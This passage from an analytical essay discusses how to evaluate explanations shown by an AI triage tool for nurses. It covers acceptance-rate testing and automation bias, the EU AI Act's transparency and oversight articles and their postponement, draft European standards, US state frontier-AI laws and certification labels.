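The hospital needs both acceptance figures, because nurses who had become suspicious of everything would also accept fewer wrong recommendations. Here the nurses rejected 30 more wrong recommendations and only 8 more right ones. If their fresh assessments are right 70% of the time, the number of patients given the right level rises from 822 to about 841 in 1,000. If the nurses had accepted 760 right and 160 wrong recommendations with the reasons on screen, as in the earlier example, the same row would have given the hospital grounds to remove them.

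A test like this is feasible but has to be large. By a standard calculation, an experiment with a good chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 35% needs about 170 wrong recommendations for each version of the tool. If the tool is wrong one time in five, that means about 850 recommendations per version, and more if a few nurses make most of the decisions. A simulation can include extra wrong recommendations to save time, but nurses who notice how often the tool fails may become warier than they would be at work.

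Small vendors could share the cost of testing a common display, although the results may not apply to a different model. A vendor that hasn't run the test should write "untested" in the row, because that is more informative to a buyer than "yes".

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law already separates some of these matters. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the triage tool would normally have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

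*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output "and use it appropriately". The instructions must always state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to test it, but they must describe its technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A checklist that treats all its requirements as equal does not make this distinction.

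The purpose of Article 13 is also consistent with treating explanations as evidence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, the Act requires transparency because some systems are opaque and complex, and deployers need help to meet their own obligations. According to another recital on the same site, compliance with transparency obligations should not be read as a sign that using a system or its output is lawful. A scorecard that gives credit for transparency encourages much the same mistake.

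However, Article 13 doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether the reasons on a nurse's screen are faithful. It does require the instructions to contain correct information, which would arguably cover a false statement in the manual about where the displayed reasons come from.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

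Awareness is a weak safeguard if nurses who know about the bias still accept wrong levels. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A regulator can count the wrong recommendations nurses accept more easily than it can check how aware they are. That count would also include the effects of a crowded waiting room, which the vendor doesn't control.

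For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This rule guards directly against wrong identifications, whether or not the system's output can be explained.

Article 86 requires deployers to give people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

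The hospital has to explain the decision, not the model's inner workings. So, as with the moral right to reasons, it might meet this duty even with the plain tool, provided its nurses really made the decision.

Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a different decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to at least let people challenge the decision. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people should learn enough to recognise a violation of their rights, including the system's purpose and the specific data it used. The specific data would be the useful part for the 81-year-old whose age a clerk entered as 18.

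### When the European rules take effect

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, will apply from 2 August 2028. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both groups.

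If a vendor puts a tool on the market before the rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A triage tool that a private hospital buys in 2027 and never significantly changes might therefore never have to meet Article 13.

It is unclear whether a patient could enforce the Article 86 right against a hospital today. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it gives rights only against the users of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, so it may cover Article 86 too.

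Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing detailed standards for how vendors can comply. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Any requirements the transparency standard sets for testing explanations could therefore matter more in practice than the general wording of Article 13.

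That standard is a draft, listed as prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft) in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to that listing, it will contain requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations in any sector. DIN, the German standards body, gives the same number to a standard on accuracy and robustness in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, probably following an earlier plan. The companion drafts fit StandICT.eu's version better. Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging and went to members for comment in May. Part 3 covers human oversight and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

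Another standard, on quality management systems, has moved faster. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that adoption alone does not bring the presumption of compliance, because the Commission first reviews whether to cite the standard.

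To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if a draft does well at the comment stage, and leaves the comments to be dealt with in the next version. If the transparency standard goes through this procedure and someone objects that it doesn't require a check on whether explanations are faithful, vendors may be able to follow the first version for some time before the organisations address the objection.

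### Acceptable risk and merited trust

Even full compliance with the EU AI Act would not settle whether a particular person should trust a system. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the EU has conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU relies on too simple an idea of trust and overstates what the regulation can do. They consider it uncertain whether the Act will win citizens' trust, and any trust it does win may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

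The distinction matters for a checklist because an authority can accept a risk for a population while the system serves some people badly. Suppose a triage tool is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children, and one patient in ten is a child. The tool is right for 87% of patients overall, so it would pass a regulator's minimum of 85%, but a parent would still have good reason not to rely on it for their child. Article 13 requires instructions to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A checklist should always have an entry for each group the system will be used on.

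A regulator still needs a threshold because it has to decide which products can be sold. But treating its approval as advice to trust a product would be a mistake.

### Disclosure and audits in American states

Three US states regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and their laws require different kinds of evidence. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, describes all three. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

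Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo one every year, starting in 2028.

These laws illustrate two ways of handling evidence, though they do not concern triage tools or explanations of single decisions. A published framework is the developer's account of what it does, and like the reasons on a nurse's screen, it may be accurate, incomplete or wrong. Incident reports and whistleblowers can contradict that account, usually after something has happened, while an auditor can compare it with the developer's conduct beforehand.

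An audit that misses most problems gives little reassurance, even if an independent firm repeats it every year. A checklist entry for an audit should therefore state which claim the auditor tested, what access they had and, if anyone has measured it, how often their methods catch a known fault.

### Certification labels

Patients and nurses will rarely read a row like the one above, so someone has to summarize it for them. A certification label is the simplest summary. Scharowski and colleagues tested such labels in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, more so when the stakes were high.

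The survey measured attitudes but did not test whether a label raises trust in good systems more than in bad ones. If certifiers awarded the label carefully, greater trust would usually be justified. Otherwise, the label would do the most damage in high-stakes decisions, where its effect is greatest.

The interviews also suggest that labels are better at easing worries about privacy and data protection than concerns about how well a model performs. Schlicker and colleagues point out that two people may reach different conclusions about the same system if one judges it by a label and the other by first-hand experience. A nurse who has watched the triage tool fail with children should not change her mind about it because a label certifies its data protection.

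A nurse learns nothing useful from the label "Trustworthy AI". A safer label would state one claim and its limits, such as "Right for 9 in 10 adults at this hospital; not tested on children". This is longer, but she can use it to judge when to be careful, and somebody can show it to be false.

### Would explainability suffer?

Vendors might neglect explainability if checklists stop awarding points for it, since they often build what buyers measure. But a vendor can earn points for displaying reasons with fluent sentences that have little connection to the model. Where a hospital needs a tool's reasons to meet its own obligations, requiring reasons gives vendors a stronger incentive than points do, because the hospital could not buy a tool without them.

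Buyers can also reward evidence without giving it a score. A hospital could judge each tool by the lowest accuracy that the evidence leaves plausible. Both tools were right 80% of the time in testing, but the vendor that tested on 100 patients would get credit for 72%, and the one that tested on 10,000 for 79%. A vendor whose faithful explanations helped auditors rule out a serious flaw would gain in the same way.

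This incentive fails when a vendor expects an explanation to reveal a problem, such as its tool relying on postcodes. Regulators therefore need the power to demand one. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to provide access to their systems and explanations relating to them. Those companies include developers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. A triage assistant built this way could fall under this power, while national authorities would supervise the maker of an ordinary triage classifier.

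A second objection is that auditors and patients may need explanations even if nurses gain nothing from them. This is true, which is why the rewritten row specifies who the explanation is for. An auditor has time to find shortcuts that a nurse would miss, so the row for auditors would contain a different claim and different tests. A poor result for nurses is a reason to change what they see and when, but it doesn't justify removing the tool's ability to generate explanations.

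But the interests of nurses and patients can conflict. Suppose reasons on the screen lead nurses to accept more wrong levels, but nurses need those reasons to tell patients honestly what affected the decision. The hospital could hide the reasons until the nurse has recorded her own assessment, then show them before she talks to the patient. Experiments in which people answered before seeing advice suggest that this order reduces overreliance but takes time. The hospital would have to count accepted errors again after this change, because a nurse who then reads persuasive reasons may still change her mind.
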